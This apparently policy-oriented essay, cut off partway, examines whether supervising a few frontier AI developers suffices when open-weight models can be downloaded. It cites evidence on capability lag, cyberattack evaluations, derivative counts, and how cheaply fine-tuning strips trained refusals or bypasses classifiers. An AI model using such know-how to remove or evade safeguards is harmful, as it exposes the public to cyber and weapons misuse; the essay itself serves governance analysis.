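# Open-weight AI models, downstream modifiers and the supervision of a few AI developers

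## Why a few AI developers are supervised, and how open weights challenge this

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model with suitable hardware and software. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and people use the model over the internet. Most law and policy on the dangers of advanced AI places its duties on the few companies that train the most capable models. This approach suits closed models well but open-weight models less well, because thousands of people who could never have trained such a model can still change one and run it where the developer can't see.

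### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts guided. The result is a large file of numbers, called weights, that costs almost nothing to copy. A developer can keep the model to itself, offer it through an app, let other firms' software send it requests, let customers adjust it on the developer's servers, or publish the weights. A few developers also publish the training data and code, and only those releases come close to what programmers mean by "open source". Most models called open source are really open-weight.

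Some developers attach licences that forbid certain uses, but a licence does little to stop someone who already has the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for a Brussels think tank, cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms prohibited it. The important question for a supervisor is therefore whether people can get a model's weights. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Some need specialised hardware, while others are small enough to run on a personal device.

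Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers look inside the model and check the developer's claims about it. Organisations with sensitive data can run the model on their own machines, and people who could never pay to train one can build on it. For models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the added risk, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts.

Much of the benefit comes through fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on a comparatively small amount of data. A team might fine-tune a model to handle a minority language, draft legal documents or take medical notes. The original developer is the organisation that trained the model from the start and first released it. A downstream modifier is anyone else who changes the model, by fine-tuning or otherwise, and the result is a derived model. A modifier with worse aims can also fine-tune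 a model on examples of the behaviour its original developer tried to prevent.

Developers try to prevent that behaviour with safeguards, but only those built into the weights come with a download. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights, so every copy refuses them until somebody trains the refusals away. Other safeguards run on the developer's servers and are not included in a download. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as smaller AI systems that watch an exchange and block the answer when it looks like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many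 probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

Classifiers of this kind are separate programs, so someone who held the weights could run the model without them. OpenAI warned in the *gpt-oss model card* for its open-weight models that some developers and businesses would have to add safeguards themselves to match the protections of its hosted products. A developer can ship a filter with the weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) think such filters are worth having because they prevent accidents and deter unskilled users, but add that anyone with the weights can trivially disable them. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models and itself publishes weights.

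Tse and colleagues note that customers can also sometimes override a closed model's safety training by fine-tuning it through the company's own service. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights would have as much control over it as someone who downloads an open model, and the stolen model might be stronger. As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft.

### The case for supervising a few developers

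In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should regulate large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. They reason that the most advanced systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and that only five to ten firms in the United States produce them, few enough for a small supervisor to get to know each one. Governments also have few people who understand the technology, and Ball and Ramakrishnan want those people to spend their time where the newest dangers arise.

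Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Startups and ordinary businesses that only use AI fall far below that threshold. The firms above it employ the people who understand the models and can afford to comply. The proposal leaves open what these firms would have to do. The lightest version would require them to disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities they find. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent safety auditors, and the strictest would resemble the constant inspection of nuclear power plants.

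In their view, rules that apply to models work less well because nobody has found a good way to decide which models to cover. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1 and the smaller o1-mini, which gained much of their ability by working longer on each question. O1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill, even though it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

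Rules on how AI is used are too broad because they cover nearly everyone. Under HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered in 2025, a small firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an "algorithmic impact assessment" because the platform's software helps decide who sees the advertisement. Users also cannot do much about dangers that arise in training, such as a model's tendency to deceive them.

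The paper's comparison between drugs and banks is its most relevant part for open weights. Regulators can approve drugs one product at a time because a manufacturer's later actions do not normally make a drug riskier once it has left the factory. They supervise banks as firms, since a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan liken AI developers to banks because a hosted system with hundreds of millions of users constantly faces new kinds of attack, and its safety depends on the firm's continuous monitoring. Some dangers also arise outside any released model. A rival state might steal an important algorithm, an employee might sabotage the firm's security systems, or the firm might secretly use a powerful model internally.

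A model with published weights fits neither side of this comparison. As with a drug that has left the factory, the developer's later conduct barely affects the copies people already hold. But whoever holds a copy of the model can turn it into something else, which they can't do with the drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for watching the firm therefore depends on their expectation that, for the foreseeable future, frontier firms or their delegates will mostly build and control the most widely deployed systems.

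Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's thesis, attributes the appeal of supervising a few AI developers to the hardware they need. Huge data centres are expensive, so there are few frontier developers for a regulator to oversee. The amount of computing used in a training run gives an early, rough sign of how capable the model will be, and data centres are hard to hide. Kembery expected these advantages to weaken as small, modified and open-weight models spread. The thesis cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. If that is even roughly right, high costs will limit the frontier to a few developers at any given time, but many more will soon be able to afford to train a model with a given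 dangerous ability.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not discuss open weights by name, but they come closest when they answer the objection that their scheme would cover too little. They argue that if models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons, supervising the largest developers would still be necessary, because the newest systems would bring their own dangers, but it might no longer be enough. They concede that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everything behind the frontier. They consider a second scheme for the firms just behind, but doubt that those firms would stay few for long. They say legal limits on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might achieve little without close cooperation between states. The only measure they endorse without much hesitation is heavy spending to make critical infrastructure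 harder to attack.

This answer is candid about a gap that is hard to close. A $1 billion spending threshold exempts startups because they spend little, and for the same reason it exempts anyone who downloads a finished model and alters it for a tiny fraction of that sum.

### The argument from open weights

Set out in premises, the case against relying on few-firm supervision runs as follows.

1. Supervision works through things a developer can do to a model it controls, such as adding a filter, closing a user's account or withdrawing the model.
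2. People can download models that are close to the frontier.
3. Those who download a model can cheaply remove its safeguards or add abilities to it.
4. The dangers that matter travel with the weights.
5. Downstream modifiers lie outside the law's duties, or beyond practical enforcement.

Therefore, supervising a few firms misses part of the danger.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 are factual claims that experiments or records of misuse can support or undermine. Premise 5 is mostly a matter of law. A legislature could make its first half false by imposing a duty on modifiers, though finding those people and making them comply would remain a practical problem. Premise 1 is a matter of both fact and law, because it depends on what a developer can technically do to a model and what a supervisor may order under statute.

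The conclusion is modest, and its importance depends on how far each premise holds. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading downloadable models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber abilities, according to Hedlin. If they trailed by many years, modifiers could spread only old dangers. If safeguards survived tampering, they would continue to protect people after release, whoever held the copy.

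People who otherwise agree that AI is dangerous disagree about premise 4. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, danielms (2026) argues that the greatest danger is AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. That would take enormous computing power and the strongest internal models, which only the frontier companies have, so on this view it is right to focus supervision on those few firms. Similarly, Tse and colleagues leave loss of control over AI out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Both sources have a commercial stake in that answer, since danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models (and says so) and Z.AI publishes them. The argument still has force for loss of control, but much less for misuse, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological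 weapon, where the person who holds the weights can be the danger.

Premise 5 concerns the supervisory perimeter, the line between the actors and models that a supervisor's duties cover and those they do not. Jurisdictions draw this line differently. EU law treats some modifiers as regulated providers in their own right. In the United States, even some original developers may fall outside the perimeter, because the administration reportedly exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary review of new frontier models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

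### A fix for a closed model, and for one already downloaded

A case from June 2026 illustrates Premise 1. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. While the order stood, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and public access returned the next day.

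The shutdown cut off customers everywhere because of an order about foreigners, and the new classifier interrupts more harmless programming work than the old one did. Anthropic also found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so this did not make that ability unavailable. But the shutdown did show that the developer had complete control over one model. The developer could turn the model off, repair the system around it and turn it on again, and every user got the repair at once.

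Now suppose a supervisor finds a similar flaw in an open-weight model that people have already downloaded 100,000 times, and orders the developer to fix it. The developer can train and publish a corrected version, but each existing copy stays faulty until its holder replaces it. If nine in ten holders do so, 10,000 faulty copies remain, and the people who want the faulty behaviour have the most reason to keep theirs. The developer cannot see what they do with those copies. It can ask Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, to remove the old files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts such removals as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere.

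A developer cannot switch off a model whose weights are public, as Anthropic first did with its model. OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune its gpt-oss models to get past their refusals, and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the same June order and concludes that export controls can still do some good once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

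The comparison covers only what happens after release. A supervisor can also demand tests before release, a written plan for handling risks, outside audits and protection against theft, and a developer that intends to publish its weights can meet those demands as well as any other. Tse and colleagues examined which measures in an existing risk framework still work once a model's weights are public. For models of moderate risk, the framework relied on checking users' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers deploy it. All of these fail after the weights are published, so developers have to address the risks at earlier stages, such as when choosing the training data. Premise 1 is therefore largely wrong about supervision before release, though it is right about most supervision afterwards.

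The main reply to the challenge from open weights is that few organisations can train a model near the frontier, and each must still decide whether to publish it. Supervising those organisations therefore also covers the decision on which every derived model depends. A developer can make this decision in stages, as Z.AI did when it let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions before publishing the full weights. But this reply holds only if some supervisor has authority over every such organisation, because, as Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release.

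## How close downloadable models are to the frontier, and who publishes them

Premise 2 of the argument is that people can download models close to the frontier. Researchers usually measure the distance as capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and a downloadable model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and eight months, which is short enough to support the premise. The estimates vary with the ability measured and the tests used, and they exclude models that companies have not released.

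### What a lag in months means

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an exact definition. Suppose a developer publishes a model on date D, and the model scores S on some test. If T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or higher, the lag is D − T. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests. That matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

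The lag shows how long ago closed models had the ability that open models have now, but not how much closed models have improved since. Figures from Lyptus Research, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, give a rough estimate of that improvement. Lyptus rates a model by the length of the hacking tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Since 2024 that length has doubled about every 5.7 months, and open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months too. If both figures hold, the best open model can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

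The lag also differs from one ability to another. A downloadable model might be three months behind on general tests of programming, mathematics and science but seven months behind at attacking a computer network. A supervisor worried about cyberattacks needs the seven-month figure. If a company tests a new model internally for two months before releasing it, open models trail the internal version by two months more than a comparison of released models would show. Outsiders can rarely measure this longer lag.

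### Lag on general tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used this score to compare the best open and closed models on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. On average, that date was four months earlier.

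That figure depends on a lenient rule for when an open model has caught up. To allow for noise, Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index on random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When they instead required the open model to have the higher score on the actual results, the lag grew to six months. They also warn that the true gap is wider whenever a company has a stronger model it hasn't released.

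The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, has reported somewhat longer lags. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

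There is little sign that the general lag is heading to zero. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than the later figure of four months. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) drew a line through past gaps that reached zero around 3 December 2026, about six months after it was written. On that day, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

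An open-weight model can still beat a model from one of the leading companies. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in October. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, but it did so within weeks.

### Lag on cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. The estimate of four to seven months comes from its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which uses two kinds of test.

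One test consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

The other test used simulated networks. In "The Last Ones", a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. Clark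 (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes the larger gap on the networks as a sign that open models generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

In earlier internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, UK AISI found a lag of six to ten months. The fall to four to seven months therefore looks real, and GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 in CAISI's own cyber tests. In April 2026, however, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI warned in July that nobody knew whether open models would make similar jumps.

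Tests of Kimi K3 suggested at first that downloadable models might take a while to catch up with the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The assessment also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, to see how far models could turn a flaw into a working attack. K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

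By the end of the year an open model had matched that jump. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither could complete the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights in November. UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Epoch AI's October estimate is at the upper end of the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

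Even with a steady lag, downloadable models become more dangerous at about the same pace as closed ones. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners, so K3.1 Pro was probably most people's first chance to run a model that strong at hacking without a developer's filters.

These estimates cover only cyber ability, and UK AISI says not to infer anything from them about other abilities. Applying "four to seven months" to biological weapons would therefore be a guess.

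### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests makes the biggest difference to the measured gap. In CAISI's evaluations, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5% on a set of mathematics olympiad problems, so that test could hardly have revealed a gap. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

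Private benchmarks tend to show longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks. That is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation. The newsletter Interconnects points out that open models do very badly on a few unusual tests and surprisingly well on many others that no developer is likely to have trained for.

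Developers' own figures deserve more caution. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that could not have leaked into its training data. In August Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This need not contradict the lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI found, because Z.ai also said that the model was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them or running a complete attack, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense*.

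Results also depend on how hard the tester tries to draw out a model's ability. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The number of tokens a model can use matters far more. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete 3.1-hour hacking tasks with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with a limit of ten million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, closed models would need about ten months of ordinary progress to make that 3.4-fold gain, which is longer than open models' lag behind them.

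An attacker might therefore make up for using an older model by running it longer. Open models are cheap enough for that. At the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI estimates that a full attempt at its simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 only until step 11 and then stalled, so extra spending may not get a weaker model past the hard steps. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' results and thinks it slightly underestimated what those models can do.

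Distillation may explain some of the unevenness. Distilling a model means training another model on its answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same skills independently. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises this as a possible reason for K3's weak results on exploits. If a closed model's filters block answers about writing exploits, a developer copying that model would have few such answers to train on. Open models would then look close to the frontier on everyday work but further behind on the abilities that worry supervisors. This explanation remains a conjecture, and K3.1 Pro's later results suggest that any such weakness doesn't last long.

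The lag can also shrink suddenly, which an average over many months would hide. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 about two months earlier. KrASIA notes that Z.ai had not changed the base model; the improvement came from further training.

### Who publishes capable weights

Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the leading Chinese open-weight models. In November 2025, CAISI already saw a growing number of Chinese firms at the open-weight frontier. Outside China, the French company Mistral has published Large 4 and Amazon has published Ergo.

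Several other large companies publish some models but keep their strongest ones on their own servers. The table gives examples, mostly from Epoch AI's records of how people can get each model.

| Company | Weights published | Access only through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, Qwen3.8 | Qwen3-Max, Qwen 3.6 Plus |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Meta | Llama series | Muse Spark |
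| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.5 |

OpenAI's releases in August 2025 show how large the gap between a company's open and hosted models can be. The company published gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 on Epoch AI's index, and two days later released GPT-5, which scores 150, as a hosted product. Meta has changed the most, since its Llama models made it the best-known Western publisher of weights, but it offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own service. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus closed, but Hedlin counts the later Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models, so the company has not stopped publishing its best work altogether.

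The companies that do publish their strongest models have started to offer them as a hosted service first and release the weights later, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, customers could use the model but not yet download it (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In October it announced K3.1 Pro as a hosted model and promised the weights by 4 November (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*).

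Moonshot also said it had removed hacking data before publishing K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If so, removing the data still left the model able to match Mythos 5 at hacking in UK AISI's tests.

Premise 2 therefore depends on a few companies' choices. If they all stopped publishing their strongest models, as Meta has, the lag would grow by about a month every month for as long as closed models kept improving, though nobody could take back the existing copies.

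### What a supervisor can do with four to seven months

Suppose a closed model crosses a danger threshold on 1 January, for instance by completing a simulated network attack in most of its attempts. With a lag of four to seven months, a downloadable model would cross the same threshold between 1 May and 1 August. UK AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. The one recent case that allows a check is consistent with it. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, within the expected window of 9 October to 9 January.

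A supervisor can help most in January by getting the closed model to the people who defend important systems, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equivalent. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos 5 for this purpose. A supervisor can also tell hospitals, banks and utilities roughly how long they have before attackers catch up. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a general call to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this as a sign that the agencies no longer expect to keep strong hacking tools out of the wrong hands.

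From about April the supervisor should test each promising open-weight model as soon as it appears. Staged releases help because the supervisor can test a model before its weights are published. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after its launch and four days before the deadline for releasing its weights. They reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. A supervisor could have used those four days to request a delay, or to order one if it had authority over the developer.

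The calculation assumes that the supervisor learns of the crossing on the day it happens. If the tests take until March, the supervisor loses two months of the window. If the supervisor can test the closed model two months before its release, the window grows to between six and nine months. This is a good reason to demand early access from the few companies at the frontier.

It also assumes that the lag stays the same and that "crossing" means the same thing for both models. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts in the July and August results, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. Whether open models have already crossed the threshold therefore depends on whether a supervisor counts a single success or requires success in most attempts. The single success may be the better guide to what attackers can do if they can make many attempts.

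The window would be shorter if somebody stole the closed model's weights, and longer if no company published a model that strong. Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, far too many for a home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. In the example, well-equipped groups would get the dangerous ability between May and August, and people with an ordinary gaming computer would get it by about the following January.

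## What downstream modifiers can change in a released model

Premise 3 of the argument is that people who download a model can cheaply remove its safeguards or add abilities to it. The evidence strongly supports the claim about safeguards when they are trained refusals. The claim about abilities is only partly true. People with a small budget can draw out skills that a model nearly learned in training, but they need scarce material and some expertise to teach it a subject that the developer kept out of the training data.

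### Kinds of modification

A modifier can fine-tune a model by adjusting all of its weights or by training a small add-on called an adapter, which takes much less memory than training the full model. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one model. Quantization, a common form of compression, stores each weight less precisely. A model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a high-end graphics card in a home computer. A modifier can also connect the model to tools without changing its weights, such as a search engine or a terminal where it can run programs.

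Quantization lets more people run a model but adds no new knowledge to it. Tools can supply information that the weights lack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning, merging and quantization among the changes that can weaken a model's safety. It points out that researchers have mostly tested defences against fine-tuning alone.

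Distillation is different because the new model is trained on another model's answers, which doesn't require access to that model's weights. A developer can distil a closed model by paying for its answers, so keeping weights private does not prevent distillation. Fine-tuning and distillation often overlap. DeepSeek made its "distilled" models by training other companies' open-weight models on answers from its own R1, so each is a fine-tuned version of one model and a distillation of another.

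Distillation makes it harder for a supervisor to trace where a model came from. Researchers can often identify a fine-tuned model's parent by comparing weights, but a model trained from scratch on another model's answers has no inherited weights to compare. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that developers rarely disclose distillation in any standard way. Users therefore usually can't tell whether a model's refusals came from its own developer's training or from another company's model.

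### How many derived models there are

Hugging Face hosted 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, including 441,895 labelled for text generation, according to *Spanner* (2026). These totals include both original and derived models. Nobody has a complete count of derived models, because uploaders choose whether to name a parent model and Hugging Face does not verify what they write. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent. It also describes Reflection-70B, which its makers marketed as a breakthrough fine-tune in September 2024 until other users compared its weights with those of existing models and found that the claims did not hold up.

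Among the models that name a parent, Alibaba's Qwen family has the most descendants. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models. Qwen has 4.7 times as many derivatives as Meta's Llama, which puts Llama at about 32,000. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026.

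Alibaba's count is about twice as high, at more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Such totals depend heavily on the counting rule. One count might include only a model's direct descendants while another also includes their descendants, and many entries are the same model in a different format. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes an IBM language model with 18 direct descendants, of which five were fine-tuned and 13 were quantized copies. A supervisor interested in changed behaviour would need to examine only the five fine-tuned models.

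Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* finds that fine-tuning became more concentrated during 2025 on models from Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek. The analysis leaves out derived models with five downloads or fewer.

Use is even more concentrated, with about 1.5% of the repositories on Hugging Face receiving 99.2% of the downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news digest's summary of the August report. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,875 models accounted for almost half of the 2.2 billion downloads it examined from between June 2020 and August 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models, for instance by quantizing them, received over 22% of recent downloads. Most of this activity has little to do with dangerous abilities, since half of the downloads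 in 2025 were of models with 406 million parameters or fewer, thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.

This concentration helps a supervisor somewhat. Most of the fine-tuned models that people use are built on models from a few original developers, and a supervisor could check the most popular derived models first. But 1.5% of nearly three million repositories is still more than 40,000, and popularity is a poor guide to danger. An attacker needs only one copy of a model and has no reason to upload the altered version.

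### Why trained refusals come off so easily

Someone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters and account checks. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that even a filter that stays on can't stop the holder from changing the weights. The developer therefore has to rely on safeguards inside the weights, which in most models are trained refusals.

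A little more training can remove a model's refusals because the developer adds them late in training. The model acquires most of its knowledge earlier, in pretraining, when it learns from trillions of tokens of text. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to decline dangerous requests, which mostly changes how the model responds and leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier researchers who compared the effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around a model's abilities.

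Removing a model's safeguards can take very little data, time and money. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough. It also cites a 2024 experiment that compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten examples and less than $0.20 of fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service. But OpenAI can inspect the training examples, close the customer's account or end the service.

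Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. They often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights. But according to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, including five with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings to find the most damaging one. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers counted an attack only if the model's score on a general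 test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth, because a model that complies with everything but has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, though Mistral-7B-Instruct had already scored 0.64 before any tampering. A smaller trial suggests that larger models are no more resistant to tampering, as a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93.

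Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. A defence called TAR lowered the worst score of one published Llama model by 0.12, but that model's general test score was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended version. The most encouraging result came from a much weaker attack, with few training steps and little harmful data. A defence called Booster, tuned against that attack, cut one Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, so such a defence might stop a careless modifier. Against a full-strength attack, however, every version of the defences they tuned in this way still let the score reach at least 0.82, which suggests these defences would hardly delay a determined modifier.

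Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. In the same tests, one Llama model averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could therefore unintentionally weaken the model's refusals, and would find out only if it repeated the safety tests afterwards.

Many people deliberately remove a model's refusals and publish the result. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of these versions, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Anyone who wants a model without refusals can usually download one instead of altering a model themselves.

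### Adding ability with a thousand examples

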